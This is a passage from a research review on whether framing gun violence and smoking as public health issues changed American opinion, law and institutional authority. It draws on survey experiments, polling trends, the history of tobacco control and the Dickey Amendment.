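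This 19-point gap is far larger than the effects of most climate messages, but the two arguments push opinion in opposite directions. There was no group that heard neither argument, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The safety argument was about the danger of guns in schools and didn't mention injuries, suicide or prevention, so it wasn't a health argument.

The arguments had a clear effect on Republicans and independents but not on Democrats. The difference between the Republican and Democratic results could easily be due to chance, so it is only weak encouragement for campaigners who want to reach their opponents.

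Haider-Markel and Joslyn ran another survey just after the mass shooting at Columbine High School that April. When interviewers simply asked who or what was most to blame, 3% of people named guns or weak gun laws. The share was 17% when interviewers first mentioned that many people blamed weak gun laws. This prompt had a clear effect only among Democrats. People can therefore adopt a new explanation for a shooting quite readily, but perhaps mainly when it fits their party's views.

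*Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Menon, Perera and Barry of 3,000 American adults in autumn 2024. Some participants read about an invented mass shooting and a Republican politician's response to it. The politician offered condolences, blamed mental illness and violent criminals, or supported "red flag" laws, which let courts temporarily remove guns from people who seem dangerous. None of these responses detectably changed views on six gun policies or on the causes of gun violence.

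Menon suggests that political polarisation explains the result. The study also provides some evidence against the idea that blaming mental illness draws people away from gun control, since a single statement of that kind had no such effect. But each response was only one sentence long, and with about 600 people per group, the study could have missed effects of 4 or 5 percentage points.

### Warnings about injury

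Alsan, Schwartzstein and Stantcheva (2025), in *The Universal Pursuit of Safety*, came closer to testing a health message. They surveyed nearly 6,000 Americans, about 60% of them gun owners. Some watched a video explaining that suicides and accidents are more common in homes with a gun, and that families may be legally liable if a child uses the gun to commit a crime. A control group saw no video.

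The video made both gun owners and non-owners more concerned about the harm guns can do, but the effects were generally short-lived, and it did not change people's views on policy. Because the video combined medical and legal risks, it is unclear which of them raised concern.

Other owners watched a video about the Byrna, a weapon designed to stop an attacker without killing. The video made them willing to pay more for one and more supportive of policies to encourage such weapons. These effects lasted longer than the warning's, especially when the video included an endorsement by Sean Hannity, a conservative television host. They were still unwilling to give up their lethal guns.

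Alsan and colleagues attribute the difference to what people want from a gun. Owners and non-owners both said the main reason to have one was to protect themselves or their families, but they disagreed about whether it made them safer. An owner who thinks a gun prevents more harm than it causes can accept that accidents happen without changing their mind about gun laws. A less lethal weapon gives such an owner another way to protect themselves.

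The comparison puts the warning at some disadvantage. Gun owners give up much less under a policy that encourages a new product than under a law that restricts their guns, so the product policy can win support more easily. Still, the result suggests that people who want to be safe may need a practical alternative as well as a description of the danger.

The kind of shooting a campaigner describes may also affect support for gun regulation. In *Portrayals of gun violence victimization and public support for firearm policies*, Berryessa, Sierra-Arévalo and Semenza (2022) had 3,410 Americans read a short news article about a shooting, and varied the kind of shooting and the victim. Participants who read about a suicide or an accident were less supportive of gun regulation than those who read about a street homicide, while those who read about a mass shooting were more supportive.

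That is awkward for a health frame, because one of its main attractions is that it includes suicides, which are more than half of US gun deaths. Describing the problem accurately may win less support for gun laws than describing its rarest and most frightening form. But the comparison was with stories about street homicide, so a story about suicide might still win more support than no story.

Participants also supported all three categories of gun policy less when the victim was Black. According to Ranney, Black Americans were 14 times as likely as white Americans to die in a gun homicide in 2021. Researchers need that figure to direct help to the right places, but emphasizing it to the public could reduce support for gun laws. An article about one victim may affect readers differently from a statistic about a population, so researchers would need to test this possibility separately.

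### Messages written for gun owners

Boine, Siegel and Maiga (2022), in *The effectiveness of value-based messages to engage gun owners on firearm policies*, tested 13 messages on 1,550 American gun owners. In the first of three stages, each person read one of five stories in favour of keeping guns away from domestic abusers. Each story appealed to different values. The table shows the statistically significant changes in average scores after people read the stories.

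| Value in the story | Support for disarming domestic abusers | Support for background checks on private sales | Willingness to campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | +0.13 | No clear change | +0.33 |
| Belonging | No clear change | No clear change | +0.17 |
| Reciprocity | +0.09 | −0.07 | No clear change |
| Freedom | No clear change | −0.06 | No clear change |
| Care | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

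The loyalty story worked best. Its narrator remembered hunting with his father and spoke of respect for the animal and the gun. The appeal to care, meaning concern about other people's pain, was perhaps the closest to a health argument, but it had no clear effect on any outcome.

Boine and colleagues argue that people value health mainly because it lets them live freely, so arguments for freedom usually beat arguments for health. But their own story about freedom did not persuade people. It began with praise for the constitutional right to own guns, then moved to freedom from being killed at home, and support for background checks fell slightly. The opening may have reminded readers why they disliked regulation.

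The two falls in support for background checks are weak evidence of backlash. Both were small and only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested many combinations of story and question. They also compared people's answers before and after reading, without a comparison group that read nothing. Next, the researchers wrote a separate message in favour of background checks for each of six types of gun owner, such as hunters and gun rights activists. None of these messages changed support.

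The most encouraging result came from the last stage, in which three-quarters of the participants read a script written from the viewpoint of public health professionals. It expressed respect for the decision to own a gun, ruled out banning any guns, and proposed keeping them from people whose criminal records suggested a high risk of violence. The other participants read statistics about gun violence. Compared with the statistics, the script raised the average score for willingness to campaign by 0.26. It made people more willing to do eight of the nine activities in the survey, including contacting an official and talking to other gun owners. The exception was donating money.

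Health professionals can therefore appeal to gun owners, at least in a survey, and figures on deaths and injuries may be a poor way to start. But the script also promised not to ban guns, and some owners may have responded to that substantial concession rather than to the respectful language. Because the survey was already long, the researchers did not ask the policy questions again, so they could not tell whether the script raised support for any law.

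Telling gun owners what other owners think can also help. *Public Opinion Perceptions, Private Support, and Public Actions of US Adults* (Dixon, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) found that both owners and non-owners greatly underestimated owners' support for gun laws. Owners underestimated support for background checks by 27 points, and non-owners by 31. The researchers then told some participants that 85% of gun owners favour background checks and 77% favour waiting periods.

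This information raised support for both policies by roughly 0.3 standard deviations among 354 students and by slightly less among 400 gun owners. It had no detectable effect on whether people signed petitions, and it did not make students more likely to take a sticker supporting background checks or gun owners more likely to donate part of a $20 payment to a gun safety group. The message had nothing to do with health, but the results show the same gap between opinion and action that researchers found with climate messages.

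### Opinion over time

Johns Hopkins University has surveyed Americans about gun policy every two years since 2013. In 2017, 85% of gun owners supported background checks for all gun sales. *Political violence, racial violence, and new gun ownership* puts the 2023 figure at 84.1%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Support among owners therefore changed little in the years around the 2018 declaration by health workers. The 2025 survey again found broad support among owners and in both parties for several measures, including safe storage laws and licences issued by local police, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Survey finds broad, bipartisan support for gun violence prevention policies* (2025).

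Other polls found similar results for the whole population. Stanford Public Pulse's *Overall Policy Direction* combines 18 national surveys from June 2022 to October 2025, a period that includes the US Surgeon General's advisory calling gun violence a public health crisis. Support for stricter gun laws stayed stable, with a majority in favor throughout.

*Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms* (Metzl, 2026) describes a less favourable trend, in which support for stricter laws has fallen and support for banning handguns is near a record low. These accounts differ partly because they cover different periods and questions. A handgun ban would take away guns people already own, whereas most owners could pass a background check.

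The gap between the parties depends just as much on which policy the question asks about. In 2023, 74% of Republicans but fewer than 30% of Democrats wanted to let school staff carry guns, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans views of specific gun policy proposals* (2023). Support for allowing people to carry concealed guns without a permit was 40% among Republicans and 9% among Democrats. These figures cover only one year, so they don't show whether the parties moved closer together or further apart as doctors began describing gun violence as a public health problem.

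Even a clear trend would not show that the health frame had caused it, because many other things affect opinion on guns. Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, used surveys from 1987 to 2018 that were under way when mass shootings occurred. After most such shootings, support for stricter gun permits rose among Democrats but not among others. School shootings raised support for gun laws in both parties. A year with many mass shootings could therefore widen the party gap regardless of the health frame.

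Who owns guns also changes over time. In the 2023 survey, 76% of new owners supported requiring a licence from local police to buy a gun, compared with 63% of longer-term owners. If many more people who share the new owners' views bought guns, support among gun owners would rise without anyone changing their mind.

For the same reasons, flat support doesn't prove that the health frame failed. Doctors might have kept support from falling. Support for background checks also started so high that it had little room to rise. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know who had heard the health argument and how the views of similar people who hadn't heard it changed over the same period.

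High support for gun control in polls has not reliably produced laws. According to Metzl, a reported 84% of Tennessee residents disapproved of a 2021 bill to let people carry handguns without a permit, but it became law. Metzl notes that conservative gun owners vote reliably for candidates who defend gun rights, whereas public interest in reform peaks in the four days after a mass shooting. A health message that persuaded more people to favour background checks would add to an already large majority, but might not make those people base their votes on the issue.

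NRA-ILA (2025), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, argues that referendum results show the polls are wrong. It points out that support for background checks in referendums has fallen far short of the 87% or more that a 2018 Johns Hopkins report found among gun owners. It also accuses the researchers of dropping the question from recent surveys, but they asked it in 2023. The point about referendums is more serious. Some people may overstate their support in surveys, while others may change their minds during a campaign or not vote.

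### Is the health label neutral?

Many gun rights advocates hear public health language as an argument for gun control. AmmoLand's *Agenda Once More Bleeds Through in Latest National Gun Policy Survey* (2025) criticises the phrase "gun violence" for blaming an object instead of the person who chose to use it. The writer also takes "prevention" and "solutions" as signs that the Johns Hopkins researchers want to restrict guns. GunsAmerica's *Johns Hopkins Gun Control Survey Doesn't Say What Authors Want* calls their centre a special-interest group and quotes its co-director's promise to pursue policy change through "evidence-based advocacy".

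The quotation supports the complaint that the centre is not neutral about policy, although researchers can want a law and still conduct an accurate survey. GunsAmerica's criticism of the sample is weaker. It objects that the 2025 survey included twice as many non-owners as owners, but that is close to the balance in the United States, where about three in ten adults own a gun. The survey also included 460 more Democrats than Republicans. This could affect the overall figures if the researchers did not adjust for it, but not the figures for each party.

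These writers campaign for gun rights or write for gun enthusiasts, so they are not a representative sample of gun owners. But Metzl, who supports stronger gun laws, reaches a similar conclusion from years of research that includes interviews with owners. Many conservative owners see guns as a right and a form of protection, while public health workers discuss them mainly as a cause of injury. Most owners never shoot anyone, so describing guns as a health risk may seem irrelevant to their lives. Metzl adds that Republicans' support for public health authorities, including as sources of information about gun safety, fell during the COVID-19 pandemic and has not recovered.

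Ranney proposes working with gun owners from the start. In New Hampshire, health workers and gun shop owners began a project to prevent suicides, and researchers elsewhere have worked with the National Guard and with young people in shooting clubs. Early results suggest that programmes to encourage safer storage improve people's knowledge and change how they say they store their guns. These results are useful, but they don't cover opinions about gun laws.

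The National Shooting Sports Foundation, which represents the firearm industry, has joined the Department of Veterans Affairs and a suicide prevention charity in a national partnership. It also rejected the 2025 Johns Hopkins survey in *Johns Hopkins Gun Control Survey Doesn't Say What Authors Want*. The industry can evidently accept prevention as a health matter while opposing researchers who present gun laws as part of it, so cooperation may not extend to gun laws.

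Advocates of the health approach often want both voluntary measures and new laws. Ranney praised voluntary work with gun owners but, in the same testimony, supported red flag laws and legislation to encourage safer storage. Gun owners who suspect that health campaigners will eventually ask for new laws are therefore often right. If the respectful script reduced that suspicion, it did so by ruling out bans in advance. A campaigner who wants to ban some guns could not honestly give that assurance.

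Metzl suggests focusing more on measures that do not restrict guns, such as better street lighting and turning vacant lots into green spaces. Randomised trials have found that both can reduce crime, and in one New York trial, better lighting cut serious crime by about 40%. People who disagree about gun laws could support these measures for their own reasons, without accepting that gun violence is a public health problem. Nobody has shown that safer streets make them more likely to accept it.

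## How did the health case against tobacco change opinion and law?

Tobacco control is the usual example of a health argument that worked. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects polls in which the share of Americans who believed smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from 39% in 1954 to 92% in 1999. The share of adults who smoked fell from 47% in 1954 to 20% in 2013, according to *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* (Marshall, 2014), and Gallup has since recorded 11%.

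The evidence about what changed opinion and law on tobacco is almost entirely historical. It suggests that medical findings changed people's beliefs long before they led to strong laws, and that campaigners made more progress once they argued that smokers were harming other people.

### The cancer studies and the 1964 report

Health was part of the case against cigarettes before anyone had good evidence about cancer. Marshall describes a movement in the early 1900s that attacked cigarettes as immoral, unhealthy and bad for the young. Fifteen American states banned cigarette sales to adults. Cigarettes then became popular among soldiers in the First World War, and by the late 1920s all fifteen states had repealed their bans.

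The modern case began in 1950, when American and British researchers published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the American Cancer Society reported on the smoking habits and death rates of 187,766 men. That June, 90% of Americans told Gallup they had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39% believed it did. The table shows how belief changed in Gallup's later surveys.

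| Gallup survey | Smoking is a cause of lung cancer | Smoking is a cause of heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| June 1954 | 39% | No figure |
| June–July 1957 | 50% | 38% |
| June 1962 | 47% | 32% |
| July 1963 | 53% | 43% |
| March 1964 | 62% | 50% |
| July 1969 | 67% | 57% |
| August 1977 | 81% | 68% |
| July 1990 | 94% | 85% |
| September 1999 | 92% | 80% |

On 11 January 1964, a committee working for the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. As Nathanson (1999) notes in *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*, the committee reviewed existing studies, without collecting new data, and gave their main conclusion the authority of the federal government. By March, belief in the link to lung cancer was 9 points higher than in the previous July, with a margin of error of about 3 points on the difference.

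The report probably caused some of that rise, but belief had already risen 6 points between June 1962 and July 1963. The report's effect on policy support seems to have been brief. Marshall cites a survey sponsored by the tobacco industry in which 65% of people favoured a warning label on cigarette packets the day before the report came out. A few days later the figure was 72%, and six weeks later it was 64%.

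The long rise in belief is also weak evidence of the effect of a health frame. In 1949, 60% of adults told Gallup that smoking was harmful, so many people already saw cigarettes as a health issue. Doctors then gave them new facts about a particular disease, the one Americans feared most. The rise took 45 years, long enough for many people who had doubted the evidence to die and for others to grow up hearing it.

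### Why strong laws took decades

In 1965 Congress required cigarette packets to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The same law stopped states from requiring anything stronger, and campaigners at the time thought it did more to protect the industry than the public. Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. But between 1966 and 1976 it excluded tobacco from regulation under five other laws, including the main consumer product safety law.

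The 1965 law required the Surgeon General to report every year on the health effects of smoking, and this requirement mattered more than campaigners expected. Nathanson argues that these reports did much to fuel the antismoking movement in the 1970s and 1980s.

The largest medical organisations were slow to join that movement. The American Medical Association refused to endorse the 1964 report. The American Cancer Society publicised the evidence but held that each person should decide whether to smoke. A former official recalled that its branches in tobacco-growing states had feared they would not be able to raise money if it took a stronger position. For years the society condemned cigarettes but avoided criticising the companies that made them.

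The message that smoking harms the smoker also made strong laws harder to justify. If smokers harm only themselves, the obvious remedy is for them to quit, and the government has arguably done its part by warning them. Tobacco companies kept denying that cigarettes caused disease, but they could also argue that adults should be free to take the risk, a view that even someone who accepted the medical evidence could hold.

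Corporations and Health Watch's *Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage of the Tobacco Industry* (2014) summarises a study by Pamela Mejia and colleagues of news coverage from 1966 to 1991. They found that appeals to personal responsibility dominated the industry's public arguments by the mid-1980s. Tobacco companies had begun making these appeals before the Reagan administration, which people often associate with such language.

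Journalists often treated smoking in the same way. Nathanson cites a comparison of news stories from 1960 and 1984, in which stories about smoking mainly presented prevention as up to the smoker, while most stories about the risks of drinking presented it as a matter for government.

### Harm to people who do not smoke

In January 1971 the Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, called for a ban on smoking in enclosed public places. At almost the same time, campaigners in Maryland founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP). They described nonsmokers as "involuntary victims of tobacco smoke" whose right to clean air outweighed a smoker's right to enjoy a harmful habit.

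This argument changed who the victim was and what the remedy should be. Unlike smokers, the people who share an office with them have not chosen to breathe the smoke. Many people who dislike government interference still accept that the law may stop one person from harming another. Nathanson adds that the campaigners borrowed the language of the civil rights and environmental movements, which were powerful at the time.

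In 1973 the tobacco industry warned that advertising bans were less of a threat than a growing feeling that smoking was socially unacceptable. In 1978 a polling company it had hired called the nonsmokers' rights movement the greatest single threat to the industry's survival. Tobacco companies responded with newspaper advertisements for "smokers' rights", but these had little evident effect on public opinion.

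GASP began its campaign with little direct evidence that second-hand smoke caused disease. The Surgeon General's reports first mentioned the possible danger in 1972 and did not conclude that it caused lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers until 1986. Yet 68% of Americans thought smoking was hazardous to nonsmokers by 1984, up from 46% ten years earlier. Nathanson argues this happened because people need much less proof to reject a risk others impose on them than to give up one they have chosen. Americans had also already accepted that cigarettes were dangerous to smokers.

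Nathanson describes a larger change, from 46% in 1974 to 81% in 1987. But the polls that Duch and colleagues collected show that the 81% figure comes from surveys with different questions. The 22-point increase between 1974 and 1984 is more reliable because the pollster asked the same question throughout.

Most of the new laws were local. By 1993 more than 500 communities had restricted smoking, almost all of them since 1980. The industry had powerful allies in Congress and learned to lobby state governments, but it was much less effective against local campaigns. States also passed restrictions. In 1973 Arizona became the first state to ban smoking in some public places because of the danger to nonsmokers, and by 1995, 30 states restricted smoking in restaurants.

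Health framing was only part of what led to these laws. Campaigners had already argued for two decades that smoking harmed smokers, which was at least as much a health argument as GASP's. GASP added an innocent victim, the nonsmoker, and a claim about rights. It also complained that cigarette smoke was immediately irritating, which can bother people who don't fear cancer.

A later survey of 2,501 American adults, in 2013, also found that health was one of several persuasive arguments. *Reactions to Smoke-free Policies and Messaging Strategies in Support and Opposition* reports that people rated messages about hospitality, health, and individual rights or responsibility as the most persuasive in favour of smoke-free bars and restaurants.

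Outside the United States, the tobacco industry also responded to health arguments by raising other issues. Phaswana and Peltzer's *Newspaper coverage of South African tobacco issues, 1997-2001* analysed 224 articles, of which 124 supported tobacco control and 100 were in line with the industry. The industry's main themes included the economy, lost jobs and discrimination, while supporters of tobacco control wrote about disease and death. These counts don't measure which arguments persuaded readers.

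### Why gun control made less progress

Nathanson compared the campaign against smoking with the one for gun control because they had begun in similar circumstances. Cigarettes and guns were both common products that films had made glamorous. Both campaigns began in the late 1960s and early 1970s and faced rich, well-connected opponents. By the mid-1990s, the campaign against smoking had been much more successful than the one for gun control.

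Nathanson concluded that health movements succeed when three conditions are met:

- The public as well as scientists must find the threat credible.
- The movement must be able to mobilise a wide range of organisations.
- Political opportunities must arise when its opponents are vulnerable.

Cigarettes met the first condition more easily than guns. In 1987, 87% of Americans believed that smoking caused lung cancer. In a 1993 Gallup poll, 42% said that having a gun in the house made it safer. Researchers also disagreed about how far guns were to blame for deaths. Gun control campaigners could not easily copy GASP's appeal to rights, because the National Rifle Association (NRA) was already appealing to the rights of gun owners.

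The antismoking movement also benefited from having both respectable health charities, which supplied money and authority, and local groups of nonsmokers, which made demands that the charities thought too risky. The gun control movement had little local support, and until police organisations joined in the mid-1980s, it had no allies as large or respectable as the health charities.

Gun control and tobacco control also faced different opponents. The NRA had a large, loyal membership that could pressure politicians anywhere in the country, while smokers' rights groups were little more than a front for the tobacco companies.

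The industry also lost some of its protection in Congress. Its strongest allies had been long-serving Southern Democrats who chaired important committees. As tobacco-growing states elected more Republicans, the chairs passed to northern Democrats who were less sympathetic to tobacco. The companies' growing use of imported leaf angered American farmers, who had lobbied alongside them.

A comparison of two movements can't show which of these differences mattered most. Nathanson judged each movement by its own goals and acknowledges that this favoured the campaign against smoking. Its members agreed on their goals, which included changing public attitudes. Gun control campaigners disagreed among themselves and concentrated on laws, which both movements found harder to win than changes in attitudes.

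### Other explanations for the change

The strength of the evidence is probably the most important alternative to the health frame as an explanation for the change in opinion and law. Many studies reached the same conclusion about smoking and cancer, and the annual reports repeated it. An equally skilful campaign with weak evidence might have convinced far fewer people. But evidence alone does not explain the many laws against smoking in public places, because campaigners began winning them before scientists had established that second-hand smoke caused cancer.

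Taxes and publicity could also have reduced smoking. Nathanson describes a 1981 study in *Science* in which Kenneth Warner used regression to control for changes in cigarette taxes and in media attention to the health effects. Warner concluded that the fall in cigarette consumption during the 1970s and the growth in smoking laws probably both reflected a social climate that favoured not smoking. Nathanson credits the nonsmokers' rights movement with creating that climate.

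This is the closest the historical evidence comes to separating the movement's effect from other possible causes. A regression can show that taxes and publicity do not account for the whole fall, but attributing the rest to a movement is an inference, because other changes during the 1970s could also have contributed. Nathanson makes a similar point about restaurant bans. Activists may have persuaded politicians to pass them, politicians may have encouraged the activists, or a wider fear of health risks may have influenced both.

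Company documents and lawsuits came too late to explain most of the change in beliefs. By 1990, 94% of Americans already believed that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1994, documents going back to the early 1950s showed that tobacco companies had known cigarettes were addictive and caused disease. Lawyers could use them to argue that the companies had deceived smokers, and in November 1998 the companies reached a settlement with state governments. The documents and lawsuits may still have helped to reduce smoking and strengthen laws in later years.

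Evidence that nicotine was addictive also gave campaigners another answer to the argument about personal choice. Surgeon General C. Everett Koop reported in 1988 that nicotine was addictive, and he pointed out that most smokers start as teenagers. If someone becomes addicted at 15, it is harder to describe their smoking at 40 as a free decision. Medical researchers had known for years that nicotine was addictive, so Nathanson attributes the new emphasis on addiction mainly to the industry's growing weakness and its opponents' legal strategy.

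Local newspapers may also have influenced the outcome. *Characteristics of Community Newspaper Coverage of Tobacco Control* cites evidence that journalists' positions on proposed local smoking laws affected whether those laws passed. The direction of causation is hard to establish, because an editor may be more willing to support a smoking ban in a town where most people want one.

The national averages also don't show how widely smoking rates came to differ between social groups. In 1955, men in white-collar jobs smoked at nearly the same rate (67–70%) as men in blue-collar jobs (69–74%). Smoking then fell fastest among graduates. By 1994, people who had not finished high school smoked at about the same rate as highly educated people had in 1966.

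An argument that unites people across party lines can still leave a divide between social classes. Nathanson links the class divide over tobacco to the movement's membership. Its early activists were mostly well-educated people in prosperous areas, and they were best at persuading others like themselves. Many trade union members still smoked, and the main American union federation opposed federal limits on smoking at work. Twenty-eight states passed laws from 1991 onward to protect smokers from discrimination by employers.

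### Did public support produce the laws?

Marshall matched 59 federal proposals on tobacco, mostly from the mid-1960s to 2010, with national polls about them. Of the proposals with majority support, 56% passed, compared with 19% of those without it, though there were only about 16 in the second group.

Support beyond a majority made no clear difference to whether proposals passed. They passed 59% of the time when between 51% and 80% of the public favoured them, and 56% of the time when more than 80% did. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a message could greatly improve a proposal's chances by turning minority support into a majority, but might not help at all by raising support from 65% to 72%. However, the proposals differed in many other ways, and legislators may have found popular measures easier to pass because they were milder.

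Knowing whether the public supported a proposal only modestly improved predictions of its outcome. With this information, Marshall classified 61% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 53% from guessing that every proposal would fail. Adding whether Congress was involved raised the figure to 73%, because Congress was less willing to restrict tobacco than courts or federal agencies.

### How smoking bans changed attitudes

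Laws can also change opinion, which makes the history harder to interpret. *Public Opinion on Smoking and Anti-Smoking Policies* (Pacheco, 2011) found that attitudes changed while smoking declined, governments passed more restrictions, and officials published more health reports. Because these changes happened together, their timing can't show which came first.

University of Michigan's *Public opinion lights the fire for politicians to adopt anti-smoking bans* reports that Pacheco then compared states and found that people who lived closer to a state with smoking bans were more likely to support bans themselves. In this account, a ban in one state raised support in nearby states, and politicians there eventually responded by passing their own bans.

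Pacheco (2013), in *Attitudinal Policy Feedback and Public Opinion*, studied how attitudes changed as states banned smoking in restaurants at different times. After a ban, people viewed smokers more negatively and considered second-hand smoke more harmful. Those who had lived with a ban for a long time were also more supportive of further restrictions in public places.

States did not adopt bans at random, so attitudes may have been changing faster in the places that passed them. The finding is still plausible, because people who have eaten in smoke-free restaurants for several years know what a ban is like and no longer have to rely on predictions from either side. A ban also makes smoking less visible and may lead people to think the government considers smoking dangerous to others.

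Marshall found much less evidence of this effect at the federal level. In the few cases where pollsters had asked the same question before and after a decision, opinion moved away from the decision about as often as towards it. On average, opinion moved towards the decision by less than 1 percentage point a year. The two sets of results may differ because many federal decisions concerned taxes, advertising or legal liability, which people notice less than whether a restaurant is smoky.

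France's experience also suggests that attitudes may not follow the law. Its parliament passed laws on tobacco advertising and smoking in public places in 1976 and 1990, but Nathanson wrote in 1999 that French smoking culture had changed relatively little. Weak enforcement is one possible reason, since people get little experience of smoke-free places when smokers ignore a ban.

In polls from 1964 to 1987, no more than 23% of Americans supported a complete ban on smoking in restaurants. Gallup (2011) reported that by 2010, Americans favoured a total ban in restaurants when given a choice between a total ban, separate smoking areas and no restrictions. For other places, such as bars, hotels and workplaces, they were generally more likely to prefer separate areas.

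Smokers also remained less concerned about second-hand smoke. In another 2011 report, Gallup found that 35% of smokers considered it very harmful, compared with 59% of nonsmokers. Overall, 54% did, a share that had barely changed in a decade, although new studies had continued to link second-hand smoke to disease.

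## Does a health frame change which institutions take charge?

A health argument can help bring new institutions into an issue, but it doesn't give them legal power to act on that issue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate tobacco on health grounds and lost in court. Congress took gun research money away from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and returned some of it more than 20 years later. A health finding did allow the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases, until the agency repealed the finding in 2026. Doctors campaigning against nuclear weapons won the World Health Organization (WHO) a mandate to study nuclear war, but no authority over the weapons.

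### How issues move between institutions

The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones summarise the best-known account of this process in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. They first published the theory in 1993, after studying nine areas of policy. They define a policy image as the way people understand an issue, and a policy venue as an institution with the authority to make decisions about it.

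Baumgartner and Jones argue that a small group of officials, legislators and companies often controls an issue for years, helped by a favourable image. In one of their examples, nuclear power, public attention once focused on scientific prestige and the promise of electricity "too cheap to meter". When such an image weakens, institutions that had no part in the issue can claim authority over it. If they oppose the existing policy, their involvement makes the image worse, which attracts more politicians and agencies. Baumgartner and Jones call this positive feedback and use it to explain rapid changes in policy on nuclear power, pesticides and smoking.

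People can change their position on an issue without learning anything new about it. Most issues have more sides than anyone can consider at once, so people concentrate on a few, and they may change their position when a neglected side becomes prominent. A health frame is meant to cause that kind of shift. For example, a legislator who has always known that coal smoke causes asthma might vote differently once the debate is about asthma.

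Politicians prefer to spend time on issues where they expect something to happen, so a prominent report can start a rush of activity by changing what they expect their colleagues to do. A warning from doctors could therefore bring an issue to a new committee without changing many voters' minds.

Usually, however, pressure from one side provokes resistance from the other, and policy changes little. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback. Because their theory allows for both outcomes, it can explain almost any history afterward but is a poor guide to what will happen next. They acknowledge that researchers have a limited understanding of how a neglected side of an issue becomes prominent. Researchers can still use the theory to decide what to look for, namely whether a health institution gained authority and whether it then strengthened the health argument.

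### Tobacco

From its founding until 1996, the FDA denied having any authority over tobacco. It then argued that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. Tobacco companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the FDA in March 2000, according to Ballotpedia's page on the case.

In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the majority called early deaths from tobacco "one of the most troubling public health problems facing our Nation today". But they reasoned that because the FDA could not find cigarettes safe, the law it relied on would have forced it to ban them, and Congress had clearly chosen to keep them on sale. Over 35 years Congress had also passed separate laws on tobacco, including rules on labels and advertising. The Court held that these laws left no role for the FDA, according to Tobacco Control Laws,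 a collection of legal cases.

As Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts, tobacco's worsening image encouraged the FDA to claim authority over it. The theory is less able to explain why the claim failed, since the judges who rejected it accepted that tobacco was a grave health problem. Congress did not give the FDA this authority until 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking.

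Local governments acted sooner by restricting smoking, as did the states that reached the 1998 settlement with tobacco companies. Baumgartner and Jones credit most of the action behind the settlement to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and other states copied. The states' case depended on medical evidence, because they wanted the companies to repay the cost of treating sick smokers, but lawyers ran the case. A health frame can therefore lead to strong action by institutions outside the health field.

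Health institutions gained more influence over tobacco policy internationally. In 2003, WHO member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a binding treaty negotiated through a health body. But the treaty calls for governments to coordinate across health, agriculture, trade and finance, because a health ministry usually can't set tobacco taxes or decide what farmers grow. It binds only countries that join, and the United States has never ratified it.

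### Guns

The 1996 restriction on the CDC, usually called the Dickey Amendment, is named after Jay Dickey, the Arkansas congressman who introduced it with support from the NRA. It followed some of the CDC's first research on guns. ABC News describes a study, published four years earlier, that found having a gun at home did not necessarily make people safer. Mark Rosenberg, who led the CDC's work on injuries, said the results displeased the NRA, which then stepped up its attacks on the research.

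If that account is right, the CDC had begun to do what Baumgartner and Jones describe by producing evidence that strengthened the health argument. Its opponents then used their influence in Congress to stop that work.

The amendment restricted the promotion of gun control, not research. But Congress also cut the agency's budget by exactly the amount it had been spending on gun injury research, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*. The money, $2.6 million according to ABC News, went to other subjects, such as brain injury. People interpreted the amendment as a ban, and federally funded research on gun injuries almost stopped.

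By 2011 Congress had extended the restriction to every agency in the health department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*. President Obama told those agencies in January 2013 that they could study the causes of gun violence, but Congress did not fund the research. In 2018 Congress recorded the health secretary's view that the CDC could do such research, and in December 2019 it approved $25 million for it. ABC News reported that the money would be split equally between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

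The amendment may not explain the whole gap in research. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that publications declined for about a decade, starting in the late 1990s or early 2000s. The timing fits the amendment, but publications fell in the social sciences as well as in the clinical and life sciences, so a loss of health funding was probably not the only cause.

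There is better evidence that the choice of institution affects which gun deaths researchers study. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared papers from 1985 to 2022 funded by health agencies with those funded by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the Department of Justice. A paper could cover more than one kind of injury.

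| Subject of the research | Papers funded by health agencies | Papers funded by the National Institute of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Community violence | 61% | 65% |
| Suicide | 57% | 7% |
| Accidents | 23% | 5% |
| Mass shootings | 1% | 7% |

The large difference for suicide supports the idea that when a frame brings in a new institution, that institution reinforces the frame. Health agencies pay for research on suicide, and that research gives people more reason to see guns as a health issue. But scientists who study suicide probably apply to health agencies in the first place, so the funders' preferences may not explain the whole difference. The justice figures also come from only 60 papers, and Lin and colleagues left out grants from other offices in the Department of Justice.

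Funding followed the same pattern. From 2020 to 2022, health agencies granted about $51 million a year for research on preventing gun injuries, compared with about $2 million from the National Institute of Justice. Ranney, one of the researchers, has campaigned for this funding, but the figures come from federal grant records.

The Surgeon General's advisory on gun violence did not last as long as the funding. In June 2024, Vivek Murthy, then Surgeon General, declared gun violence a public health crisis and called for a ban on assault weapons and large-capacity magazines for civilians. Kekatos (2025) reported in *HHS appears to delete Surgeon General gun violence advisory webpage* that the advisory's webpage was removed the following March. A health department spokesperson said the department was complying with President Trump's order on protecting the right to bear arms, according to Reuters'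 *US HHS drops advisory labeling gun violence a public health crisis*.

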